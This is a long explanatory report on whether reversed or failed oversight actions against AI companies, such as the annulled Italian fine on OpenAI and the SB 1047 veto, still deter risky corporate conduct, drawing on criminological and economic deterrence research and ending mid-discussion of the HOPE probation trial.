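# Do reversed or failed oversight actions still deter risky conduct at AI labs?

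## Certainty, severity and what counts as a reversed oversight action

Deterrence means preventing unwanted conduct by threatening punishment. Criminologists have studied it mostly in individuals who might steal, drive drunk or cheat on their taxes, but much of the effort to restrain AI companies relies on the same idea, that a company that expects to be punished for recklessness should be less reckless. Several of the best-known attempts failed or were reversed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within days. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI. Do actions like these still discourage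 risky conduct after they fail or are reversed, or do AI companies mainly learn from them that oversight can be beaten?

An *oversight action* is a step by a board, regulator, court, legislature or prosecutor meant to stop, punish or constrain a company's conduct. A *reversed action* took effect before someone undid it, as with the dismissal and the fine. A *failed action* never took effect, such as the vetoed bill or a lawsuit that a judge throws out. Either kind can carry a *process cost*, which is the burden the action puts on its target whatever the outcome: legal fees, lost time, disclosure, a damaged reputation.

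### How deterrence works

The theory goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and its vocabulary has changed little since. In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of the field, the criminologist Daniel Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction once someone has committed a crime, severity as how onerous the sanction is, and speed (or "celerity") as the time between the crime and the punishment. He also distinguishes *specific deterrence*, the effect of a sanction on the person or company that received it, from *general deterrence*, the effect on others who learn of it. The Italian fine could deter OpenAI in the specific sense and other AI developers in the general sense.

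Reversed actions fit this scheme awkwardly, because the target was punished and then escaped the punishment. Stafford and Warr's (1993) scheme, in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, suits them better. They argued that people learn both from punishment and from *punishment avoidance*, meaning offences that went unpunished, and that they learn from other people's experiences of each as well as their own. When a court annuls a company's fine, the company has had both experiences in the same case, and its competitors have had both at second hand. The theory doesn't specify which of the two should weigh more.

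Deterrence depends on *perceived certainty*, which is how likely a person thinks it is that authorities will detect and punish misconduct. A would-be offender can respond only to an estimate of the risk of punishment, and the social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) notes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that the estimated and true risks often differ widely. He cites research on a publicized crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then returned to their old level as the public worked out that the real chance of detection was low even during the crackdown. A reversal can therefore lower perceived certainty, or conceivably raise it, without any change in the regulator's staff or budget.

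How official action changes these beliefs is much less clear. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, called knowledge of that link "virtually nonexistent". He noted that this gap matters because, even if people who see a high risk offend less, policy deters nobody unless it can change their beliefs.

### What the research on certainty covers

The standard finding is that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Tyler ranks speed between the two. The finding is well supported, but the kinds of study behind it limit how far it applies to AI companies.

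Nagin's 1998 review describes three kinds of research. The first measures offending before and after a targeted intervention, such as a police crackdown. The second compares crime rates and sanction levels across places and years. The third surveys people about how risky they think an offence is and whether they have committed it or would. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* that the early comparisons across US states were badly flawed. High crime can overload courts and so reduce punishment, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Researchers also measured certainty as prison admissions per recorded crime, so the crime count was both the numerator of the crime rate and the denominator of the certainty measure. Errors in that count can produce a negative correlation between the two even if no deterrence exists.

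Later studies are better, and those on certainty are mostly about police. In the 2017 review, Nagin puts the most weight on sudden changes in policing that were unrelated to crime rates. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply. Fraud, which is less affected by visible patrols and is closer to what a company might do, changed less. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13%.

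The evidence on severity is weaker, though it does not all point to zero. Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending did not fall detectably at age 18, when adult penalties begin.
- A national survey found that young men reaching the age of majority put their risk of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, with no convincing change in the offending they reported.
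- In California, people facing a possible sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparison group.
- In a randomized trial, the imminent threat of a short time in jail proved a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.

The surveys come closest to corporate conduct. Nagin's 1998 review reports that people who think sanctions are more certain or severe say they are less likely to offend, including in scenarios about corporate crime, theft and tax evasion. Nagin concedes that what people say they would do may differ from what they do. The effects are also generally small. Tyler cites one review that found the link between perceived risk and crime to be modest to negligible, and a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use.

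### Detection without the consequence

Nagin's refinement of the certainty finding matters more here than the finding itself. Certainty is the product of the probabilities that the authorities catch the offender, that they then prosecute, that a court convicts, and that a sanction follows. Each step could have its own deterrent effect, but Nagin writes that the evidence pertains "almost exclusively" to the first. He concludes, more exactly, that the certainty of *apprehension* deters more than the severity of the legal consequences that follow.

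A reversed action has often succeeded at the first step and failed at a later one. Italy's regulator investigated ChatGPT, decided that OpenAI had broken the rules and imposed a fine, which was later annulled. If deterrence came entirely from the risk of being caught, the annulment would weaken it little, since OpenAI and its rivals would still know that a regulator had investigated and acted on its findings. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, can seem to support this reading because it reports no evidence that deterrence grows as conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely.

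That reading goes too far, because a lack of evidence about the later steps does not show that they don't matter. Nagin claims only that research on policing and on perceived risk does not show whether mandatory imprisonment after arrest deters. He also cautions, based on the trial on unpaid fines, that certainty has to lead to something unpleasant, even if the consequence need not be harsh. In *Getting Deterrence Right*, Mears and Stafford (2025) take the objection further. They argue that researchers usually study certainty alone, although every punishment also has some severity and some speed, and the three interact. In their example, a severe penalty may achieve little when the chance of incurring it is low. It seems just as plausible that near-certain detection may achieve little if everyone expects the penalty to be overturned on appeal.

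Nagin argues that arrest deters individuals because arrest alone can bring censure from family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever a court later decides. *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence* (Braithwaite, 2018), whose theory covers companies as well as people, likewise holds that detection sets off informal disapproval and that this disapproval is the stronger force. For a company, the reactions of customers, staff, investors and business partners are part of the process cost. A reversed action may keep much of its deterrent effect if those reactions are strong, but the finding about apprehension carries over poorly if customers are indifferent and investors approve.

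Research on how the certainty of being caught deters crime hardly applies to failed oversight actions. A vetoed bill, for example, doesn't involve detecting anyone's conduct. Reversed actions don't always concern an offence either, since a board can dismiss an executive who has broken no law.

### Why the reversal happened

Reversals differ in their reasons, and there are grounds to expect different lessons from each. Four reasons cover most cases.

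A court or investigator may examine the target's conduct and find that it didn't deserve punishment. This outcome should damage deterrence the least, because onlookers learn that the conduct was permissible and that courts and investigators can tell the innocent from the guilty. Actual offenders still have reason to fear punishment. Tyler's work on legitimacy even suggests a small gain in compliance, because people comply more readily with authorities whose procedures they consider fair, and they see a hearing before a neutral judge as part of fairness. The exception is a company that broke the rules and knows it, since it learns that it can do so and still pass a full examination.

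A reversal on procedural or jurisdictional grounds does not clear the company of wrongdoing. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's note, the court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements. Readers should conclude only that this authority could not punish this company in this way and that another authority might, but less careful readers will see only that the fine was annulled. Companies may also learn which procedural defences work, which helps them in the next case whether or not they did anything wrong. The lesson they draw from a reversal may carry more weight when there are few other decisions to learn from. According to a commentary from the Cross-Border Data Forum, Europe's response to ChatGPT produced a single enforcement decision, the one now annulled.

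Sometimes the overseer backs down under pressure from staff, investors or politicians, as OpenAI's board did. Observers then learn mainly about who holds power, and little about the conduct itself. Braithwaite recommends that regulators begin with dialogue and escalate only when it fails, and he argues that this works because the regulated party believes escalation will inevitably follow. A reversal under pressure is direct evidence against that belief. It would probably embolden the target more than any other kind of reversal, and interest onlookers who could muster similar pressure. But a leader who nearly lost their position might become more cautious, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

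Finally, the law may change because a legislature repeals the rule behind the sanction or a higher court reads it more narrowly for everyone. Companies that then do more of what used to be punishable are responding sensibly to the new law, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether they now think regulators are weak.

Real cases often involve more than one of these reasons, and the parties will often disagree about which one applied. A company that wins on jurisdiction can claim that the ruling vindicated its conduct. Because deterrence depends on what people believe, the explanation that onlookers accept may matter more than the text of the judgment.

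### Residual deterrence and counter-deterrence

There are two rival views on what a reversed or failed oversight action leaves behind. The first is *residual deterrence*, meaning restraint that remains afterward. The term comes from research on police crackdowns. Nagin's 1998 review explains that it meant a drop in crime that continues after a crackdown ends, until offenders learn that it is "once again 'safe' to offend". In *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, Barnes, Williams and colleagues studied how long the effect lasts, using a randomized experiment on police patrols at 15 crime hot spots over 248 days. They found that police got the most residual deterrence by staying away for four full days after the last patrol.

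Four days is not long, but the figure for companies may be different. Nagin gives two explanations for why such effects appear and then fade. People may overestimate the new risk and later correct themselves. Or they may dislike not knowing the odds and hold back until the odds become clear, even if their average estimate never changed. Oversight actions against AI companies are rare, so companies get few chances to learn the true risk, and their uncertainty could last for years. But the annulment of a fine makes the news, unlike the end of a patrol, so companies might learn sooner that the risk has fallen.

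The second answer is *counter-deterrence*, an increase in the unwanted conduct caused by an oversight action or its reversal. It could arise through learning. Braithwaite cites the example of tax audits that show cheats how much they can get away with. It could also arise through resentment. In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, Sherman (1993) argued that a sanction increases offending when offenders consider it unfair and stigmatizing, have weak ties to whoever imposed it, and refuse to acknowledge the shame it caused. A court that annuls a penalty gives its target grounds to argue that the penalty was unfair. Onlookers might also react to what courts do. Discussing a study in which crime rose after judges ordered US states to reduce their prison populations, Durlauf and Nagin thought it plausible that offenders took the litigation itself as a sign of weaker punishment.

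A reversal may also do little to weaken deterrence if AI companies already put their chance of punishment below about 30%. Tyler cites an estimate that perceived risk has little or no effect on behaviour below that likelihood.

Telling these answers apart requires knowing how a company behaved before the action, while it was in force and after its reversal. Under residual deterrence, safeguards adopted under pressure should survive after the pressure ends, and conduct should stay better than it was before the action. Under counter-deterrence, conduct should become worse than before the action, and worse than at similar companies that had no reason to follow the case. A return to the old level would show only that the action's effect had been lost. If learning is the cause, the deterioration should be greater after reversals under pressure than after clearances on the merits. Effects on the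 target and on onlookers need to be assessed separately because, as Sherman noted, a sanction can increase compliance in the community while reducing it in the person punished.

Official records are a poor guide to whether reversed oversight actions still deter misconduct. After a regulator loses in court, it may bring fewer cases, and the company that won may disclose less. Either change lowers recorded misconduct, which looks like residual deterrence even if actual misconduct is rising.

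## How a reversal should change expected costs, in theory

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The expected cost of the offence is roughly the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. In the basic version, only convicted offenders bear a cost, but Becker noted that one could add the costs of arrests, detentions and trials that end without a conviction. The model needs that addition to cover reversed and failed oversight actions, because those may be the only costs the target bears.

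A single probability of conviction is also too coarse, because a reversal directly affects only the last of the steps from detection to punishment. *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence* (Entorf, 2012) gives German figures that show why it helps to track each step. Courts convicted 64% of crime suspects in 1981 and only 42% in 2008, yet throughout that period they convicted between 81% and 84% of the people who came to trial. The share of suspects convicted fell because prosecutors dropped more cases before trial.

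Oversight of a company has a similar chain. Let *d* be the probability that an overseer detects misconduct, *a* the probability that it then decides to act, and *s* the probability that the action survives, meaning that it takes effect and nobody undoes it. With *c* for the process cost and *S* for the size of the sanction:

Expected cost = d × a × (c + s × S)

Suppose that *d* = 0.5, *a* = 0.6, *c* = 5 and *S* = 100, in any unit of money, and that nine in ten actions survive. The expected cost of misconduct is then 0.5 × 0.6 × (5 + 90) = 28.5. If a reversal convinces the company that only three in ten actions survive, the expected cost falls to 10.5, and a risky project worth 20 to the company becomes worth pursuing. If the overseer also becomes timid, so that *a* falls to 0.2, the expected cost is 3.5, about an eighth of what it was originally.

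The process cost still deters a company after the overseer loses in court. The company still thinks that the overseer may find out and act, so it still expects legal bills and bad publicity. The process cost is small in this example, so if no sanction ever survived, the expected cost would be only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. But suppose that *c* is 40, because an investigation would drive away customers and delay a stock market listing. The same drop in survival then lowers the expected cost from 39 to 21, and it can never fall below 12 as long as the overseer remains as likely to act. Halving *a*, because the overseer has become timid, weakens deterrence more than halving *s*, because *a* multiplies both the process cost and the expected sanction, while *s* multiplies only the sanction.

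Some evidence suggests that the steps after detection matter, a question the research on policing leaves open. In a meta-analysis of 700 studies that Entorf summarizes, the statistical evidence for deterrence was stronger when researchers measured the certainty of punishment as convictions per reported crime (a median t-value of −3.5) than when they measured it as the share of crimes that police solved (−1.9). A t-value reflects how clearly an effect stands out from noise, so stronger evidence doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect.

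If survival falls, legislators could try to compensate with bigger penalties. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that potential offenders combine all the elements into one expected cost. It quotes the economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why a criminal should care whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. By that reasoning, tripling *S* to 300 would exactly offset the fall in *s* from 0.9 to 0.3. Becker said it depends on attitudes to risk. People who like risk respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage change in its size, and people who dislike risk do the opposite. A start-up that will fail unless it gets ahead of its rivals may behave like a risk-lover, in which case bigger fines would not make up for frequent reversals.

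The formula also gives every percentage point of risk equal weight, which is doubtful when the probability is low. In the example, the probability of a lasting sanction falls from 27% to 9% and then 3%. Entorf cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight.

### How far one reversal should move beliefs

The fall in *s* from 0.9 to 0.3 was an assumption. How much a company should revise its estimate after one reversal depends on how much it knew before.

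Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown success rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like tallies of past successes and failures. The expected success rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of both, and each new case adds one to the matching parameter. Someone with a Beta(9, 1) belief expects 90% of sanctions to survive, about as firmly as if they had seen ten cases. One reversal lowers their estimate to 9/11, or about 82%. Someone with a Beta(1.8, 0.2) belief also expects 90% to survive, but only as firmly as if they had seen two cases, so one reversal lowers their estimate to 1.8/3, or 60%. In the worked example, the expected cost of misconduct falls from 28.5 to about 26 for the first observer and to 19.5 for the second.

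AI companies are much closer to the second observer. They have few precedents to go on, so a single annulled fine should rationally change their expectations a lot, and so should a single upheld one. One upheld sanction would raise the second observer's estimate from 0.60 to 0.70, but the first observer's only from 0.82 to 0.83. Either observer would need to see nine upheld sanctions in a row to return to 0.90. A tax authority might reach that number in weeks, but an AI regulator could need many years.

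This calculation can understate the effect of a reversal because it treats cases as separate, each with the same chance that the action survives. A court ruling that an authority lacks jurisdiction may decide every later case of the same kind. The calculation can also overstate the effect if a company's lawyers expected to win on appeal all along. If they held a Beta(0.6, 1.4) belief, for example, their expected survival rate was already 0.30, and a reversal lowers it only to 0.20. People may not update their beliefs this way, either. Entorf mentions punished offenders who think another punishment is unlikely because they have already been punished once.

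A reversed action can still leave more deterrence than if the overseer had never acted, because onlookers also learn that the overseer was willing to act. Suppose an onlooker initially thought, without much confidence, that the overseer would act on only 20% of the misconduct it detected, a Beta(0.4, 1.6) belief. The expected cost of misconduct is then 9.5. News of the sanction raises *a* to 0.47 and the expected cost to about 22. The reversal lowers *s* to 0.60 and the expected cost to about 15, still well above the original 9.5. In this example, a researcher who compared conduct just before and just after the reversal would see deterrence fall, while one who started from before the original sanction would see it rise.

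### When undoing a sanction strengthens deterrence

A company deciding whether to comply has to consider what could happen to it if it complies, as well as if it doesn't, because overseers sometimes punish the innocent.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of enforcement, set out the argument and credit its main point to Png (1986). Let *p* be the probability that the authorities investigate someone, *f* the fine, *A* the probability that they mistakenly acquit a violator, and *C* the probability that they mistakenly convict someone who complied. A violator expects to pay p × (1 − A) × f, and a complier expects to pay p × C × f. A person therefore breaks the rule only if the gain exceeds the difference:

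gain > (1 − A − C) × p × f

Wrongly acquitting violators and wrongly convicting compliers weaken deterrence to the same extent. Deterrence depends on the gap between the two groups' chances of punishment, and both errors narrow it. An appeals court that removes wrongful sanctions widens the gap, so it should strengthen deterrence. The table shows this with made-up numbers, taking p × f as 30.

| What the appeals court does | Violators punished, if investigated | Compliers punished, if investigated | Expected penalty for violating rather than complying |
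|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 20% | 21 |
| Undoes only the wrongful sanctions | 90% | 0% | 27 |
| Undoes half of all sanctions | 45% | 10% | 10.5 |
| Undoes half of the violators' sanctions and none of the compliers' | 45% | 20% | 7.5 |

The last row might describe a system in which the worst offenders have the best lawyers and so win more reversals. In general, reversals strengthen deterrence only if they lower compliant companies' chance of punishment by more percentage points than violators'. There is no reason to expect this when a court annuls a penalty on jurisdictional grounds, because the court doesn't consider whether the company complied.

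The same argument weakens the case for relying on process costs. If overseers investigate compliers a third as often as violators, compliers expect a third of the process cost that violators expect. Only the other two-thirds gives anyone a reason to comply, because labs bear the first third just by being in the business. Polinsky and Shavell point out that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities, and expensive investigations that end without a penalty could do the same.

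Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the effect on deterrence depends largely on the kind of mistake. A speed camera can misread a driver's speed, or it can misread a number plate and send the fine to the wrong person. Drivers risk being fined for someone else's speeding whether or not they speed themselves, so that risk gives them no direct reason to speed. This limits how far Png's argument applies to crimes such as murder and robbery. The objection matters less for oversight of AI companies, because regulators usually know whose product they are investigating and the dispute is about what the company did.

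Another of Lando's points is more relevant to AI. Png assumed that people either comply or don't, but drivers can choose any speed. If they fear that a speed camera reads too high, they may stay well below the limit. Lando argues that wrongful punishment is more likely to increase caution in such cases, unless measurement is so poor that slowing down hardly reduces the chance of punishment. Safety testing is also a matter of degree. A company that fears an unjustified fine might test more than the rules require, then cut back once courts start correcting the regulator's mistakes. It would be less cautious but still compliant, and an outside observer could easily confuse reduced caution with reduced compliance.

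*Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) defends the conventional view against Lando. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012), which also includes a laboratory experiment, shows that if people dislike risk or losses, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. Correcting wrongful convictions would then be worth more than the table suggests.

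According to *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less informative, because fewer of the people who have one are guilty. This weakens the stigma and therefore deterrence, even for the kinds of mistake that Lando considered harmless. Similarly, if courts keep annulling a regulator's decisions, customers and investors may stop taking its accusations seriously. In that case *c* falls along with *s*, and the process cost that remains after a reversal is less dependable than the first example implied.

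### Defiance

In all of these models, a reversed sanction can at worst remove a reason to behave well, but in Sherman's defiance theory a sanction can also give its target a new reason to behave badly. He defined defiance as an increase in offending that results from "a proud, shameless reaction to the administration of a criminal sanction". In an expected-cost calculation, defiance adds to the gain from misconduct. If a project is worth 8 to a company and misconduct costs 10.5, the company should not go ahead, but its leaders will if getting back at the regulator is worth another 3 to them.

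In Sherman's theory, punishment that seems unfair provokes defiance only if the person also has weak ties and refuses to accept the shame. *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010) sets out his predictions for people who think their punishment unfair but don't meet both of the other conditions. Those with strong ties are deterred if they accept the shame and unaffected if they deny it. Those with weak ties who accept the shame are unaffected or perhaps deterred.

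Bouffard and Piquero's test of the theory gave it partial support. They used records and interviews for 212 men born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia and had at least one contact with the police. Of the men who thought the police had treated them fairly at the first contact, 52% had further contacts, compared with 61% of those who felt unfairly treated but had strong ties. Among men with weak ties who felt unfairly treated or stigmatized, the figure was 79% for those who accepted the shame and 67% for those who denied it. The theory predicted that the men who denied the shame would be the most defiant, and they weren't, but there were only 12 of them. The measures were also crude. Finishing high school stood in for strong ties, and men counted as denying shame if they said they had feared nothing after the contact. Bouffard and Piquero suggest that unfairness and weak ties may matter more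 than shame.

None of this involved companies, though Sherman intended his theory to cover collective entities as well as individuals. Bouffard and Piquero do cite one study of corporate crime, by Paternoster and Simpson, in which people saw the chance to challenge an unfair law as one benefit of breaking it.

A reversal could make a company more or less defiant. A judgment that the regulator acted unlawfully confirms the company's grievance, but it also removes the penalty and shows that the wider legal system can be fair. The company might then defy the regulator but still respect the courts. Braithwaite argues that punishment increases both deterrence and defiance, and that defiance is usually the larger effect until punishment becomes severe. He bases this loosely on more than 50 psychology experiments about reactions to coercion. If he is right, a reversed sanction could be worse than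 either a lasting sanction or none, because the company still resents being punished but escapes most of the penalty.

### How the overseer reacts

A reversal also changes the overseer, and that could matter more than what companies learn about *s*. In the worked example, the overseer's loss of nerve cut *a* from 0.6 to 0.2. An overseer that loses staff or funding after a public defeat may also detect less. If *d* then fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected cost would drop from 3.5 to 2.1.

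The overseer could instead prepare better after a defeat. Suppose it drops its weaker cases and acts on 40% of what it detects instead of 60%, but 80% of its actions now survive. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 0.4 × (5 + 80) = 17, compared with 10.5 if it carries on as before and keeps losing. A fall in the number of cases therefore doesn't prove that the overseer has become timid.

In theory, a regulator might prepare its cases less carefully if it expects a higher court to catch its mistakes, or more carefully if it fears losing. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014) modelled criminal trials rather than regulation, and found that a right of appeal can lead trial courts to put in less effort, so appeals do not necessarily reduce errors. The result depends partly on whether the decision-makers care about their reputation or about the good of society.

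Holding back after a defeat can be a sensible strategy. Braithwaite compares a good sanction to the sword of Damocles, which works by hanging over someone's head and loses its mystique once it falls. He cites a study in which a warrant for arrest deterred domestic violence better than an arrest did, and trials in Canberra in which offenders feared future enforcement less after going to court than after meeting their victims in a mediated conference. In the updating example, *s* stays at 0.9 while a power is untested and falls to 0.6 after one defeat. But companies that never see an overseer act will eventually doubt the threat and lower their estimate of *a*, which multiplies everything else.

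### Predictions that evidence can test

These theories disagree about who should change their behaviour after a reversal, and when.

- If process costs do most of the deterring, people should behave better after an investigation or prosecution that ends without a penalty, and the improvement should be larger where the process was more burdensome.
- If people learn about *s* in the way the Beta example describes, a reversal should matter most where there are few precedents and where it came as a surprise. Competitors who follow the case closely should react almost as strongly as the target.
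- On the legal-error account, conduct should hold steady or improve when courts clear compliers and leave violators' penalties in place. It should get worse when reversals have nothing to do with guilt.
- Defiance should be concentrated in the target, because onlookers did not suffer the insult. It should also appear when the risk of punishment hasn't changed, and be strongest in people or companies with weak ties to the overseer.
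- If the overseer's retreat is the main problem, the number of new cases should fall first and conduct should deteriorate gradually as companies notice. Learning from the reversal itself should show up within days or weeks of the news.

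## Surveys and experiments on how people revise perceived risk

To deter someone, a sanction has to raise their estimate of the risk, and the higher estimate has to change what they do. If people learn from a reversal that sanctions can be beaten, their estimate falls and deterrence weakens. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly with young offenders, volunteers in laboratories and managers answering questionnaires. No published experiment appears to have imposed a penalty on people, revoked it and then measured how they behaved. The best available substitutes are studies of unpunished offences, audits that missed undeclared income and courts that made mistakes.

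### What young offenders learn from arrests

The most detailed evidence on the first step comes from the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed 1,354 young people from the Philadelphia and Phoenix areas for seven years after courts found them guilty of serious offences. Researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then annually, and took their arrests from official records (Loughran, Brame and colleagues 2015, *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*). *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran 2011) uses these data to fit a learning model similar to the Beta example. In this model, people learn from the ratio of their arrests to the crimes they say they committed.

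For someone who had committed one crime, an arrest raised the perceived chance of being caught by 6.3% compared with no arrest. The model uses the ratio of arrests to crimes, so one arrest for ten crimes would have about a tenth of that effect. Undetected offences lowered the estimate. These modest revisions are closer to those of the well-informed observer in the Beta example than to those of the poorly informed one, which makes sense because about three-quarters of the sample had been to court before. Anwar and Loughran also found that more experienced offenders responded less to an arrest, as the Beta example predicts.

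But the model counts arrests regardless of what the courts did afterwards, so it provides evidence about *d*, the probability of detection, but not about *s*, the probability that a sanction survives. People may learn something quite different from an arrest that ends in dropped charges than from one that ends in a conviction, and this analysis can't distinguish the two.

The same study bears on whether a reversal in one area of law weakens deterrence in another. An arrest for an aggressive crime such as assault raised the perceived risk of both aggressive and income-generating crimes, perhaps slightly more for aggressive ones. Loughran and colleagues later described the effect as confined to the type of crime involved, but the original study found only partial separation between the two types. If companies learn in the same way, one that defeats a privacy fine might also worry somewhat less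 about safety regulators.

Some research has found that punished people think punishment is less certain than unpunished people do. One possible explanation is selection, meaning that punishment falls on the most committed offenders, who thought the risk was low beforehand and still think so afterwards. The other is *resetting*, a form of the gambler's fallacy in which people who have just been caught think it would take extraordinary bad luck to be caught again. A company that reasoned this way would feel safer after being fined, even before any court annulled the fine. Selection could also mislead researchers, because if regulators mostly pursue companies that never took the risk seriously, a fined company's later recklessness may have nothing to do with the fine or its reversal.

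### When a change in perceived risk changes conduct

In the Pathways sample, the effect of perceived risk on offending depended on how high a person's perceived risk already was. Offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose from about 30% to 90%. It hardly changed below 30% and fell steeply above 90%. This matches the threshold that Tyler cites. A fall in perceived risk from 60% to 40% should therefore weaken deterrence much more than a fall from 25% to 5%. Deterrence would weaken most among people who had thought punishment almost inevitable and then watched someone escape it.

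For income-generating crimes, perceived risk also deterred people more strongly when they were less sure of their estimates, if those estimates were near the low end. A reversal might therefore preserve some deterrence if it leaves companies unsure what a regulator can do. A ruling that the regulator has no jurisdiction, for example, would remove that uncertainty along with the penalty.

The study also compared young offenders sent to an institution with those on probation. Those sent to an institution averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, compared with 0.63 for those on probation, but the difference essentially disappeared once the researchers matched offenders on their backgrounds. Longer stays did not reduce offending either. So a harsher penalty after conviction had little visible effect on these offenders' behaviour. That is mildly reassuring about reversals, because cancelling a penalty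 that adds little deterrence should do little harm. But everyone in the comparison received some sanction, and a company whose fine is annulled may end up with none.

### Ineffective audits and mistaken courts

Tax researchers have long debated the *bomb-crater effect*, a form of resetting in which taxpayers cheat more just after an audit because they think another is unlikely to follow soon. The name comes from soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters, believing that no shell would land in the same place twice.

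The bomb-crater effect may partly be an artefact of how researchers measured it. In laboratory experiments on tax compliance, participants typically earn money, decide how much to declare and face a chance of an audit. Kasper and Alm compared how declarations changed among audited and unaudited participants. Declarations fluctuated considerably in both groups, with little difference between them, and the effect did not appear. An experimenter who looked only at the audited group could have mistaken these ordinary fluctuations for a reaction to the audit. It is easy to make the same mistake with a single company whose conduct gets worse after a court victory.

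In contrast, Kasper and Rablen (2023) found in *Tax compliance after an audit* that participants lowered their estimate of the audit risk after an audit when selection did not depend on what they had declared. Whether compliance then rose or fell depended on what participants could learn from the audit, how badly they had misjudged the risk, and a statistical problem called censoring. For example, someone who already declares everything can only stay as compliant or become less so.

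The result closest to a reversed sanction comes from another laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, which varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered. Effective audits increased later compliance and ineffective ones reduced it, and participants who had been relatively compliant reacted most strongly. Participants who had an ineffective audit learned that the authority could examine their return and miss the evasion, which is worse for deterrence than not knowing how good its auditors are. A company that breaks the rules and then wins on appeal learns something similar. The result also suggests that average effects near zero, like the one in the bomb-crater experiment, could hide opposite reactions to good and bad audits.

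Field evidence is roughly consistent with this. Beer, Erard and colleagues, in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally raised later compliance, while postal audits sometimes lowered it. Postal audits are cheaper for the authority, and the process is probably less of a burden for the taxpayer too.

Still, an ineffective audit differs from a reversed penalty. The authority in the experiment never discovered part of the evasion, whereas a regulator whose fine is annulled in court has usually already found what it was looking for.

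Two laboratory experiments by Rizzolli and Stanca come closer to the later stage. Participants chose whether to steal from others, knowing how likely it was that a thief would mistakenly escape punishment and that an honest participant would mistakenly be punished. Both kinds of error substantially increased theft, and wrongful punishment increased it more. This supports the legal-error account, in which a court that removes only wrongful sanctions strengthens deterrence.

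Rizzolli and Stanca's explanation is that people dislike risk. A thief who wrongly escapes a fine also has the stolen money, so the sum saved is worth less to them than the same sum is to an honest person who is wrongly fined. When the experiment was adjusted to hold the expected benefit of stealing constant after accounting for this difference, the two errors had the same effect. Rizzolli and Stanca found no sign that people stole more because they resented the possibility of unjust punishment. This is only slight evidence against defiance theory, because the errors came from fixed probabilities and there was no regulator to resent.

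The participants also knew the error rates from the start, so they did not need to infer anything from a surprising verdict. Outside the laboratory, onlookers may not know that a conviction was mistaken. Rizzolli and Stanca cite a point from Isaac Ehrlich, an economist of crime, that convicting an innocent person can strengthen deterrence if would-be offenders assume the person was guilty. Publicly correcting the mistake would remove that extra deterrence, though it would also improve the incentive to comply.

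In a theft game, Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair found that people stole less under a weak threat of punishment than under a stronger one, and that theft fell only when the sanction became more severe still. They concluded that the threat of a sanction may displace people's own reasons for behaving honestly. If so, a reversal that leaves a moderate threat in place might do more harm than one that removes the threat altogether, though one game is weak evidence for that.

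Researchers could easily adapt these designs to test reversals directly. They could fine participants for stealing, then refund some of the fines on appeal, telling some of the refunded participants that they had been cleared and others that they had won on a technicality. Comparing these groups with people whose fines were upheld and people who were never fined would distinguish between most of the explanations in the previous section.

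### A trial of near-certain punishment

Hawaii's HOPE programme applied the idea of certainty to probation. At an initial hearing, a judge warned probationers that the court would strictly enforce the conditions of their probation. Violations led to swift hearings and small, predictable sanctions, usually a short time in jail. Supporters credited the programme with large reductions in drug use, violations and returns to prison, and other states began to adopt it.

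The US Department of Justice then funded a larger test. Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, ran a randomized trial in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas according to CrimeSolutions, a government database of programme evaluations. The trial did not reproduce Hawaii's gains, and HOPE cost more than ordinary probation. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage*, courts revoked probation for 25% of the HOPE group and 22% of those on ordinary probation, and reconvicted 28% and 26% respectively.

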